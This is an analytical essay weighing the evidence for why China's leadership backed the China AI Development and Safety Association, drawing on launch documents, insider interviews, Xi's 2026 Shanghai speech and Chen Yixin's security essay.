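The founders' stated purpose is better evidence for the participation explanation than the launch in Paris in front of foreign scientists, which observers who favour that explanation often cite. Xue Lan told the audience that the body would help implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme from 2023, and would represent China in talks with safety institutes abroad, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The location is weaker evidence because the governments that CnAISDA wanted to meet had gathered in Paris that week, and Britain and the United States had also announced their institutes at a summit. The launch was also public in China, where platforms including Weibo carried it live. Concordia AI noted extensive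 coverage in Chinese state media.

The website also seems to be for foreigners. In February 2025 DigiChina found that it existed only in English, that many of its links did not work, and that it named ten experts without explaining their roles. AI Frontiers still found no Chinese version in October 2025. A body that meant to guide Chinese developers would surely have written something for them in Chinese. But the members have their own Chinese websites, and the broken links suggest that someone put the site together in a hurry for the summit, so the lack of a Chinese version may reflect low priority rather than a foreign focus.

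Singer and colleagues think the founders may have put "safety" first in the English name, but not the Chinese one, to reassure foreigners while keeping development as the priority at home. This is plausible, but the founders were not very consistent about the name. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a United Nations audience a slide with the English name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese. The organisers' own English account of the Paris launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph. Fu called the body a "Network", while the website used "Association". Another possible explanation for the final order is that "AI safety" is the standard English phrase for the subject, while the Chinese name follows Xi's usual wording.

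CnAISDA's lack of a testing mandate is the strongest evidence against concern about risk as the reason for the Party's support. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that CnAISDA would test models as the British and American institutes do. But three of its members already test models themselves, and a government worried about risk might see no need for a fourth tester. It would still want someone to get the results to people with the power to act on them, and CnAISDA has no visible authority to do that.

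We can infer very little about motive from the network structure, because Canada, France and India also spread the work of their safety institutes across existing organisations. When a questioner in Paris asked why China had no institute, Fu answered that a network let everyone take part and share knowledge, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). However, CnAISDA differs from its French and Indian counterparts in subject. When those two governments announced their bodies in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. A few weeks later, the Chinese founders included catastrophic risk in their launch document, although the topic was going out of fashion. They could have left it out if they had only wanted to fit in at the Paris summit.

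The launch in Paris, the English website, the name and the lack of testing are easy to overcount as evidence, because a single early decision to build a body for dealing with foreign institutes would explain all four. Suppose each feature is twice as likely if the Party mainly wanted participation as it is if the Party mainly feared catastrophe. Treating the features as independent gives odds of 16 to 1, so an observer who began undecided would be 94% sure that the Party mainly wanted participation. If one decision explains them all, the odds are closer to 2 to 1, and the observer should be about 67% sure.

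### The launch document

At the Paris event CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese:

1. A global framework with the United Nations as the central forum, in which safety institutes discuss common risks and governments can stop dangerous models from spreading.
2. Joint action against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.
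3. Agreement between scientists and governments on the gravest risks and on red lines, with early warnings and more spending on safety research.
4. More sharing of information about safety standards, regulation and research.
5. International research networks and expert panels to identify risks.
6. Help for developing countries, including infrastructure and platforms for testing models.

The proposals offer some support for almost every explanation of the party's backing. They give the United Nations a central role, as Chinese diplomacy has long preferred. The fourth concerns standards, and the third is about as direct a statement on catastrophic risk as any safety institute has made. None of the proposals includes a deadline or a sum of money. One is also hard to reconcile with Chinese practice. The founders wanted the world to be able to stop the spread of dangerous models, yet only the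 day before, in Paris, Fu had defended publishing models openly. She argued, against the doubts of the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, that openness helps people find and fix flaws sooner.

The two language versions mostly match, but they differ in a few places.

| Passage | English version | Chinese version, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Countries want to cooperate on "AI safety and governance" | Countries want to cooperate on AI development and safety governance |
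| Proposal 2 | Combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | Combat the making and spreading of false information |
| Proposal 3 | "Set early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Give early warning of AI that may bring catastrophic or existential risks |
| Proposal 5 | Expert panels for "risk identification and assessment" | An expert group for risk identification, testing and evaluation |
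| Proposal 6 | Help "AI-developing nations" build "AI governance capabilities" | Help developing countries improve AI safety governance |

The warning about existential risk appears in both language versions. The founders could have softened it in Chinese if they had meant it only for foreign readers.

Of the differences between the English and Chinese texts, the one in the third proposal matters most for policy. A threshold is a fixed point, such as a score on a bioweapons test, at which somebody has to act. Early warning can mean much less, so a foreign negotiator who relied on the English text would think CnAISDA had proposed something firmer than the Chinese text supports.

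The introduction fits the idea that the founders stressed safety abroad and development at home, since the English version omits "development". But the fifth and sixth proposals differ the other way, giving testing and safety more prominence in Chinese. The second proposal is slightly surprising under the political-control explanation, because supporters of that explanation might have expected the phrase about public opinion in the Chinese text rather than the English, although "false information" is broad enough to cover much political speech. Loose translation explains these differences at least as well as a plan to tell two audiences different things.

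### From Paris to Shanghai

CnAISDA did little in public for the next five months. In July 2025 it held its first major event since the launch, one of the two opening-day plenary sessions at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most important AI gathering. The conference had never given a main session to AI safety. Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several Chinese officials and scientists spoke during the three-hour session. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also released revised voluntary safety commitments for companies at the session.

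It also hosted panels at the conference on topics such as the risks from AI agents and technical verification, which would let countries check that others are keeping an agreement. According to AI Frontiers, many people in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time. This was a modest domestic effect for a body that seems to have been built for foreign work. The conference had previously been almost entirely Chinese, so a government interested only in foreign opinion had less reason to feature safety so prominently there. However, the 2025 conference drew many more foreign visitors than earlier ones.

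CnAISDA's event at the 2026 conference, held behind closed doors on the evening of 18 July, was smaller and more technical. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, Yao opened with three kinds of danger: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", by which he presumably meant that people would get worse at thinking for themselves. He then described Tsinghua's work on automating tests of frontier models. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. The guests included embassy science officials and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and several other countries.

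Much of the discussion was about mutual recognition, an arrangement in which one country accepts safety tests done under another's standards. People worried about catastrophic risk have good reason to want this, because a warning from a Chinese laboratory is of little use abroad if other countries don't trust the test. But it would also let a Chinese company test a product once and sell it in many countries. The subject therefore fits the risk and standards explanations about equally well. A closed technical workshop is a poor way to win prestige, so the format is slight evidence that status was not the only motive, although hosting may still have impressed the diplomats who attended.

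Three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua. The fourth was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, which Lingua Sinica, a research site on Chinese media, describes as a state think tank with more than 100 researchers. It mainly studies how to spread Xi Jinping's ideas abroad. The Academy belongs to the China International Communications Group, a foreign-language publisher with about 3,000 employees. The CCP's Central Propaganda Department owns the publisher, according to Lingua Sinica's *China International Communication Group*, so the Academy ultimately answers to the department.

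This event is an unusually clear link between CnAISDA's work and a Party organ. The Academy's involvement fits the participation explanation better than the political-control one, because its job is to improve China's image among foreigners, not to censor speech at home. But this is only one event, and none of the speakers the organisers named came from the Academy, which may have contributed little more than invitations and publicity.

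### Has WAICO replaced it?

In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that CnAISDA would fade quickly and that WAICO, then still a plan, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. WAICO now exists. Its 29 founders signed its agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more countries joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

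CnAISDA held its Shanghai workshop two days after the signing. The organisers' account from the following week lists the same eight members and describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in future exchanges with foreign safety institutes. The prediction had therefore not come true by then, although it was early to judge because WAICO was still settling its leadership. The two bodies also do different jobs, since WAICO belongs to many governments and can't serve as China's counterpart to the British institute.

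A weaker version of the prediction looks more plausible. The UN secretary-general attended WAICO's signing, and Xi gave the keynote speech at the conference that followed, while CnAISDA went from a plenary session in 2025 to a closed evening workshop in 2026. If the Party mainly wanted a place in global discussions, WAICO provides a much bigger one, and senior leaders have less reason to focus on CnAISDA. New funding for CnAISDA's testing work after July 2026 would therefore be stronger evidence of another motive than the same funding would have been a year earlier.

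## What interviews with insiders show

The public record shows what CnAISDA's founders built, but interviews might explain why officials agreed to it. Singer and colleagues' June 2025 study drew on dozens of interviews, along with hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and CCP documents. Two of its three authors, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, had already surveyed possible Chinese institutes in October 2024 for IAPS, using only open sources.

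### What the authors disclose

The authors disclose very little about their interviews. In the main text, they spend half a sentence on method and do not say who the interviewees were, how many were officials, when the interviews took place or what the questions were. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a Chinese official who described an internal decision to an American think tank would be taking a risk. But researchers can withhold names and still give a breakdown of interviewees by type. Johnston kept his arms control interviewees anonymous but reported the number of interviews and the interviewees' nationalities.

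Readers therefore have to work out which claims rest on interviews. The notes help, since they cite published sources for many specific facts.

| Claim in the study | Visible basis |
|---|---|
| The founders have warned about catastrophic risk for years | Published speeches, articles and joint statements |
| Zeng Yi was promoting a Chinese safety network by mid-2024 | His announcement and his UN speech |
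| Several groups competed to become the national institute | No source for the competition itself; probably interviews and observation |
| The government supports CnAISDA | Fu Ying's article |
| The planning commission may have been the sponsor | The authors' inference |
| The Party mainly wanted to take part in global discussions | No source given |

The last row matters most. Singer and colleagues give no source for their claim about the Party's motive, although they state it in the summary, introduction and conclusion. They may have heard it directly from well-placed interviewees, or they may have inferred it from the body's foreign focus and the government's enthusiasm for growth. If they inferred it, the claim adds little to what any outsider could infer from the same facts, and a reader who treated the claim and the body's design as separate evidence would be counting the same evidence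 twice.

### How the institute came about

Their account of the founding is easier to check. Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s, and the British and American institutes of November 2023 gave them a model. The first public sign of interest came in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. After comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably about a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July, Yao and Zhang made their public appeal, and the Third Plenum called for a supervision system, which some observers took as a hint that an institute was coming.

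Competition followed, as bodies resembling safety institutes appeared in both Beijing and Shanghai and websites claimed to represent China's institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed the United Nations his slide about a Chinese "network", presenting the network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. His Beijing organisation shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI" and received the British institute for a meeting in October, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk suspected similar manoeuvring inside the party-state over the location, staff and goals of a national body. Singer and colleagues recall several signs that autumn that an official launch was close, but months passed without one.

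CnAISDA finally launched in Paris in February 2025, with members from both cities. A network was a convenient way to handle the rivalry, and other countries had already used that structure. Zeng took part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences rather than his Beijing institute.

Between the UN slide and the Paris launch, one or more officials must have settled the competition and agreed that this network could represent China. Singer and colleagues don't say who did so, when, or on what grounds. Their account is good evidence that the founders would not have proposed such a body without foreign institutes to imitate. That fits the participation explanation, but it doesn't show whether officials would have agreed if they had thought loss of control was a fantasy.

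The rivalry also suggests that concern about risk wasn't the founders' only motive. Institutions usually compete for titles they value, and a national title would bring the winner influence whether or not its leaders worried about AI's danger to humanity.

### The four founders

The case that the founders are sincere rests mainly on what four of them have said over the years. Andrew Yao is among the most outspoken. He told the Shanghai conference of July 2024 that people could now make "a new species" far stronger than themselves, and asked whether they could live with it. He is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings about existential risk. His influence with officials comes from his prestige. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and his elite undergraduate programme at Tsinghua supplies talent to some of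 the country's leading AI start-ups. Xi has also written him a public letter praising his scientific work, though it doesn't show that the two men have discussed AI risk.

Fu Ying links the scientists to the diplomats. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable. Her Tsinghua centre has long held unofficial talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In her article about the launch, she admitted that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation amid geopolitical tension, but urged the great AI powers to make an exception for catastrophic risks. She is more guarded than Yao, and CnAISDA's website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues examined it.

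Zeng Yi is the most active of the four at the United Nations. He has warned the Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and he served on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI. He also signed the May 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In China, he sits on a national committee on AI governance.

Xue Lan appears to chair the same committee. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* calls him chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, and he led the advisory body that wrote the science ministry's 2021 norms on human control. He also advises the State Council, so of the four he has the most direct access to policymakers. In 2024 he, Yao and others warned in *Science* of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

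Xue has also recently spoken about AI risk to both an American and a Chinese audience, which allows a small test of whether the founders warn only foreigners. In April 2026 he and Zeng joined a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) has a transcript of Xue's exchanges with Sanders. Xue said that international efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. He described Chinese regulation as balancing innovation and safety, and avoiding heavy punishment when a nudge may work.

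Three months later he spoke to People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided the dangers of AI into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said humanity must keep ultimate control, and that AI improving itself without human engineers was "a stage that must be avoided". He also said more people in the industry were asking about a pause, but he didn't answer directly when the interviewer asked whether one could work.

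If anything, Xue was blunter with Chinese readers than in his answers to Sanders. That counts against the idea that talk of catastrophe is meant only for foreigners. But Xi had called for measures against loss of control earlier that month, so the subject was already politically safe, and Xue praised Xi's vision in the same interview. A similar interview from 2024, before Xi's approval, would be better evidence.

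Even so, the founders' concern is probably real. Fu, Xue and Zeng all raised the question of human control before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, so they can't have taken it up in order to run a Chinese one. Others in China's AI community shared their concern. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), described a significant shift over the previous two years in how that community viewed and discussed safety.

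Concern about risk does not determine which policies an expert will support, though. Before the launch, ChinaTalk named Gao Wen as someone who might help lead a Chinese institute, and noted that he had co-written a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work). Gao later said that mere fears should not restrict development.

### The central finding and its wording

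Singer and colleagues distinguish the founders' motives from the leadership's. They credit the founders with "authentic concern" about frontier risk and think the leadership mostly wanted to take part in the discussion. The distinction is sensible and explains how a cautious government could end up with such an outspoken safety body. But the claim about the founders is better supported, because anyone can look up their speeches and signatures. Singer and colleagues offer no comparable evidence of the leaders' reasons.

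The paper's summary and introduction also word the finding differently. In the summary, the government's backing "likely stems primarily" from aspirations for global participation, which means that participation is more likely than not the main motive. In the introduction, the CCP's support "may stem in large part" from those aspirations. A motive can explain a large part of a decision without being the main one, and "may" doesn't indicate how probable the explanation is. Someone who believed that fear of catastrophe mattered just as much could accept the introduction's wording but not the summary's.

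The paper's conclusion calls CnAISDA a "passport to important conversations" for the leadership. This describes what the body is useful for, which isn't necessarily why anyone approved it. These differences in wording may be unintentional, but the disclosed evidence supports the introduction's wording better than the summary's.

In a follow-up article in AI Frontiers in October 2025, they made a different comparison, calling frontier safety a lower priority than AI development and economic growth. This claim is easier to defend because it concerns visible policy, but it doesn't establish why the Party backed CnAISDA. Leaders who put growth first could still have approved it out of fear, as long as it didn't slow growth, and it put no new restrictions on Chinese companies.

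The original study set a test in advance, which was whether the Shanghai conference of July 2025 would show top leaders engaging seriously with frontier safety and lead to concrete commitments. The results were mixed. Safety had a main session for the first time, and companies renewed their voluntary pledges, although DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, did not sign this time. Premier Li Qiang used his speech to promote a new organisation for AI cooperation. The authors concluded that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action on global risks. That fits their view of the leadership, but it would also fit leaders who were worried but slow to act.

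### Other first-hand accounts

The Geopolitechs notes on Paris draw on several side events at the summit and on conversations with Chinese participants, some of them private. According to the notes, the Chinese delegation was aggrieved because its members believed that the Biden administration had used the network of safety institutes to standardise model testing within the West, in effect creating a regulatory system that excluded China. Some Chinese experts feared that China might then feel forced to set up rival standards.

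This account dates from soon after the launch, so later events can't have influenced it much. It supports both the participation and standards explanations, since the delegates resented losing a seat and a say over tests. But their resentment doesn't prove why Beijing approved CnAISDA, and the author mostly met people whose work was international.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects conflicting impressions from several visitors to the Shanghai conference of July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety in practice as security and control of information. He found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI laboratories, though it was gaining attention in some safety institutions. Paul Triolo believed that Chinese thinking had changed a great deal in a year, and called Xi's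 remarks on safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

The two men may both be right, because they spent time with different people. Graylin's account of safety draws on laboratories and people near the regulators. Triolo's is mostly about the institutes that test models and study risk, and he spoke on a panel about international cooperation. Both are experienced observers, and they left the same city in the same week with very different pictures, so the choice of interviewees can largely determine the answer. It therefore matters that Singer and colleagues don't say whom they interviewed.

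These conversations also took place at a conference that ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian think tank, calls a "shopfront" where China presents its products and its ideas on governance to foreigners. Xi's words there are still evidence of Chinese policy, but what people said in private is less reliable because they had come to make a good impression.

Graylin also found insiders who seemed not to know what their government was planning. Heads of Chinese laboratories told him that they faced no official pressure to stop publishing their models. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with large technology companies. Graylin suggests that the laboratories had not been told, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was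 narrower than it sounded. The laboratory heads may also have known and preferred not to tell an American visitor. If they couldn't or wouldn't describe a policy that directly affected them, a professor's account of why the Party approved CnAISDA deserves some caution.

Staff of Concordia AI have better access to Chinese scientists than most foreigners do. The organisation convenes safety discussions in Beijing and worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework for managing frontier risks. It also promotes a cause, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia began a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by disputing the claim by influential people that China doesn't care about AI risk.

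Its founder, Brian Tse, later conceded that China's approach had focused mainly on actual, present harms to people and society, according to a September 2026 report by the Arabic news site Arab48. He said that rapid jumps in model capabilities, prominent incidents and the automation of AI development then made safety a higher priority. Tse has good reason to present Chinese concern as strong and long-standing, which makes this concession more credible. If most of the change came after early 2025, it can't explain the approval of CnAISDA, but he doesn't date it precisely. A government focused on present harms could also have had some worry about larger ones.

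### How far to trust the interviews

Interviewees often want something from the conversation. Several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of chips are more likely to test less thoroughly. The argument may be correct, but Chinese laboratories would have wanted the chips even without a safety reason.

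The interests of CnAISDA's founders and their colleagues could also bias their testimony, in either direction. Someone who wants foreign partners to take the body seriously would exaggerate how much leaders fear catastrophe, while someone who wants credit for creating it might say that leaders had little interest until experts persuaded them. Singer and colleagues' account is close to this second story. It is more credible if most of their interviewees had the first incentive, because they would then have spoken against their own interest, but we don't know who the interviewees were.

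A Chinese expert who agrees to meet Carnegie researchers probably values international dialogue, and may assume that the government approved CnAISDA for the same reason. People in the Ministry of State Security or the Party's central offices are much less likely to give such interviews, and they may have had different reasons for supporting the body or letting it go ahead. The interviews would therefore tend to support the participation explanation even if the Party's reasons were mixed.

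Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government had approved the body. This is the best indication that the interviewees were not close to the decision, and people who don't know who made a decision are unlikely to know why. Some of them may have known and not said so, but then they would probably have withheld the reasons too.

The authors didn't invent the prestige motive after the fact. In November 2024, three months before the launch, two of the three, Elmgren and Guest, wrote in ChinaTalk that leaders in Beijing would have to see an institute as adding to China's prestige. They also thought it might take the form of a consortium, and named Yao as a natural leader. These were good predictions, but they also show that Elmgren and Guest already expected the answer they would later give. Researchers who expect to hear about prestige may ask more questions about it,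 or give more weight to interviewees who mention it.

The sources are also less independent of one another than they seem. Elmgren and Guest wrote the IAPS survey and the ChinaTalk article, and co-wrote the Carnegie study and the AI Frontiers follow-up with Singer. Sheehan, whose article they cite on Yao's standing, commented on drafts of the Carnegie study. Much of the founders' testimony also comes through their own institutions. For example, Xue's institute published the transcript of his answers in Washington, and Fu's centre, Tsinghua CISS, produces the podcast *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), which has a segment on why China has raised AI safety on its agenda. These ties don't make the accounts wrong, but they make agreement among them weaker confirmation.

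Singer and colleagues could strengthen their finding without naming anyone by reporting how many interviewees were officials and how many of those officials had direct knowledge of the approval. Other researchers could interview the groups in Beijing and Shanghai that lost the competition, since they have less reason to flatter the winners. Staff at the British institute might remember what their Chinese contacts said they wanted in October 2024, before those contacts had to explain a launch.

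The most useful document would be whatever proposal the founders sent to the government, because experienced policy advisers use the arguments they expect to work. If it was mostly about China's absence from the international network, that would suggest that officials cared about participation. If it was mostly about loss of control, that would suggest that officials were already worried about it, or at least that Yao, Xue and Fu thought they could be persuaded to worry.

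## What Party and state texts say at home and abroad

Outsiders can't read whatever proposal CnAISDA's founders sent to the government, but the Party and state also publish texts about AI. Those written for domestic readers are a better guide to what worries the leaders than those written for foreign readers, because they do little to impress foreigners.

### How analysts read the texts

Analysts usually look at the rank of the body that issued a text, the intended audience, where a topic appears, any new wording, and the explainers that officials publish afterwards.

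Texts from higher Party and state bodies carry more authority because lower bodies have to follow them. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) gives limited weight to the science ministry's 2021 norms on human control of AI, because a single ministry issued them as soft law. In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained almost the same phrase on human control, which gave it the top leadership's approval. This made the phrase stronger evidence of official policy, but not clearly of worry about AI's risks, because Xi addressed the initiative to other governments and the phrase had also become part of Chinese diplomacy.

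Domestic and foreign audiences overlap, since foreign analysts read People's Daily and Chinese officials study what Xi tells foreigners. But a Party decision that sets tasks for ministries has a different main purpose from a speech at the United Nations.

Where a topic appears in a text can show how seriously the drafters took it and what they thought it was about. Xiaomeng Lu notes in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come at the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI, or in a brief list with other governance topics. Officials tend to repeat set phrases for years, so new wording attracts attention. Explainers can help show which meaning of *anquan* the drafters intended.

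These methods are better at identifying policy than belief. In Colville's interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Sheehan was asked how well senior leaders understood AI. He said "we don't really know" and suggested looking at whom they listen to, such as Andrew Yao.

### Domestic texts from 2017 to January 2026

The State Council's 2017 plan was mainly about development and China's standing in the world. It also introduced the slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放), which Xi still uses, according to ASPI. Senior leaders said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks that, in context, they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not the behaviour of AI systems. He told Colville that when the Party talked about AI *anquan* in the past, it mostly meant ideology, political stability and online content. The political-control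 explanation therefore fits the early texts well.

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 departed from this. In the official English translation, the leadership called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause is in a subsection on public security governance, which also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological dangers. Sheehan is confident that the clause is not about censorship, because the decision covers AI-generated content in a separate section.

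But the clause comes immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, so the drafters could have been thinking partly of hacked infrastructure. An official follow-up explainer mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but none of the frontier risks that concern Western researchers. A later opinion article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, came much closer to those risks, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. But an opinion article, even in that newspaper, has less authority than an official explainer.

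The Economist went further than Sheehan, calling the decision Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the "doomers" seriously, according to a passage that MIRI quotes. That is a lot to infer from one clause that doesn't specify how AI might cause a disaster. Sheehan's more modest conclusion, that the Party had begun to class AI with large-scale threats to the public, is easier to defend.

In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) begins with Xi's call for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", then turns to national mobilisation, self-reliance and practical applications. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the official summary of the session contained the Chinese government's first mention of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from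 AI. It was also the first time the government had called AI a "global public good", a phrase better suited to diplomacy.

Zheng Nanning was the expert who briefed the Politburo that day. Concordia AI reported that three months later, at the Shanghai conference, he warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. The leaders had therefore chosen to hear from someone who took this danger seriously, although outsiders don't know whether he raised it with them. Even if he did, the choice of speaker is weak evidence of the leaders' own concern. Gao Wen, who briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, afterward wrote about catastrophic risks but later argued that fear should not restrict development.

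In January 2026 the Politburo held another study session, this time on future technologies. According to Rebecca Arcesati in the DigiChina forum, Xi warned there about loss of control, though not specifically about AI. Outsiders normally see only summaries of these sessions. Still, the warning suggests that Xi didn't adopt the idea just for the foreigners he addressed in Shanghai six months later.

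Of these texts, only the 2017 plan, the plenum decision and its follow-ups appeared before the Party approved CnAISDA, so an argument that fear of catastrophe led to the approval has to rest mainly on one clause from 2024. The later texts could still reflect a concern that leaders had held privately for some time.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave his fullest public statement on AI at the opening of the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. Early in the speech, he asked how humans should "get along with thinking machines". The official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), goes on to make four main points: open and innovative development, secure and controllable AI, respect between civilisations, and global governance.

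In his second point, Xi told his audience to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Inherent risks (内生) arise inside a system, such as from a design flaw, while secondary risks (衍生) follow from its effects on the world. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always stay under human control. "Early warning" is an ordinary term in Chinese disaster planning, and the Third Plenum decision had already used it for biological dangers. Xi's use of it is therefore weak evidence that he was influenced by CnAISDA's founders, who had asked for early warning of catastrophic AI risks seventeen months before.

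At the end of the same paragraph, Xi said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not put one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but the obvious target is American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. His idea of a safe world for AI includes China being able to buy the technology it needs.

Xi mentioned "loss of control" only at the end, after listing aid for developing countries. He said that because AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", governments had to make oversight precise and effective and keep refining measures against loss of control. The Chinese term, 失控, is also the everyday word for a car or a crowd that is out of control. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that go wrong, and calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

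The official translation usually renders Xi's word *anquan* as "security", as in the question of how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an unofficial bilingual version edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety" in the same sentence.

Newspapers including the Wall Street Journal took Xi's support for open source as an endorsement of AI models that anyone can download, but ASPI's Alex Colville points out that Xi used the broader slogan from 2017. Two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that its next model would be open, though its previous one was closed. That suggests the company took the speech as encouragement or knew in advance what Xi would say, but it may simply have had commercial reasons.

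Xi gave numbers only for his promises of help. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 places on AI training programmes and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. It would also set up cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings. He made no comparable promise on safety, such as funds for research or a date for new rules. The speech is therefore weak evidence that China would give something up to reduce AI risk.

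### Different readings of the speech

Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. She thinks the best evidence of such concern is the mention of inherent risks, which could reflect a growing worry about unpredictable systems. But the day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power. A leader could want human control in this broader sense without having considered whether a superintelligent system might act against its developers.

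Lu finds the speech more significant because safety was the second of Xi's four points, and because he had given it more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. The conference matters because it was a domestic event. She sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift but leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic. She also thinks China has a growing incentive to show that it shares the concerns of people abroad, including the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for red lines on AI in 2025.

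Xi's audience may not have wanted to hear about loss of control. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that the speech was aimed at developing countries, not Washington. Those countries mostly want access to AI, and Xi could have pleased them with training places and open models alone. If Costigan is right, the warning did little for Xi's main diplomatic aim, which makes it slightly better evidence of concern about risk. But the warning may have been part of the diplomacy if Lu is right about the incentive to reassure signatories of the red lines.

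*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps most of the speech's second point, including early warning and human control, but omits the sentence about loss of control. If diplomats had regarded that sentence as the speech's main message to the world, they would surely have kept it. They probably cut it because it was part of a rhetorical ending. The omission is weak evidence against the idea that Xi included the sentence to win over foreigners, but it also suggests that the phrase foreigners have quoted most was not central to the speech.

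Kendra Schaefer expects the speech to have practical effects, probably more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. Arcesati is less sure whether it will lead to more technical safety research or just tighter official control of the industry. The two outcomes would suggest that Xi was worried about quite different things.

### Chen Yixin's essay

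The September 2026 essay by Chen, the minister of state security, is a better guide to the security organs' view. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. The essay appeared in a magazine run by the CAC, the internet regulator, so Chen was writing largely for officials.

Chen's essay opens with Xi's guidance on developing AI (translated in Cowhig, 2026). Chen describes AI as a strategic industry that China must not miss, then calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". He turns to the dangers only after this, with political security first on his list. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises all six areas of risk.

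| Area | Chen's concern |
|---|---|
| Politics and ideology | Hostile forces use AI-generated material and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Cybersecurity | AI makes it easier to find weak points in computer systems and attack critical infrastructure |
| Espionage and data | Foreign agencies collect secrets with AI tools, and Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products |
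| Technology and supply chains | Other countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security |
| Social governance | AI develops faster than laws, ethical standards and regulators |
| Military affairs | Algorithms increasingly help to determine how accurate strikes are, and could decide battles |

In five of the six areas, the danger comes from other people, usually foreigners, and in the remaining one it comes from slow regulation. As China Daily describes them, none of the areas involves an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes.

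The fourth area repeats Xi's complaint about overstretched national security. It shows that a Chinese security text can define AI risk broadly enough to include both an American export ban and a terrorist's virus. Chen's remedies include a national platform for monitoring risks, more security reviews, new laws, and research into chips and basic software. That research would make China's AI less dependent on foreigners, but it would not obviously make the AI less likely to cause a catastrophe.

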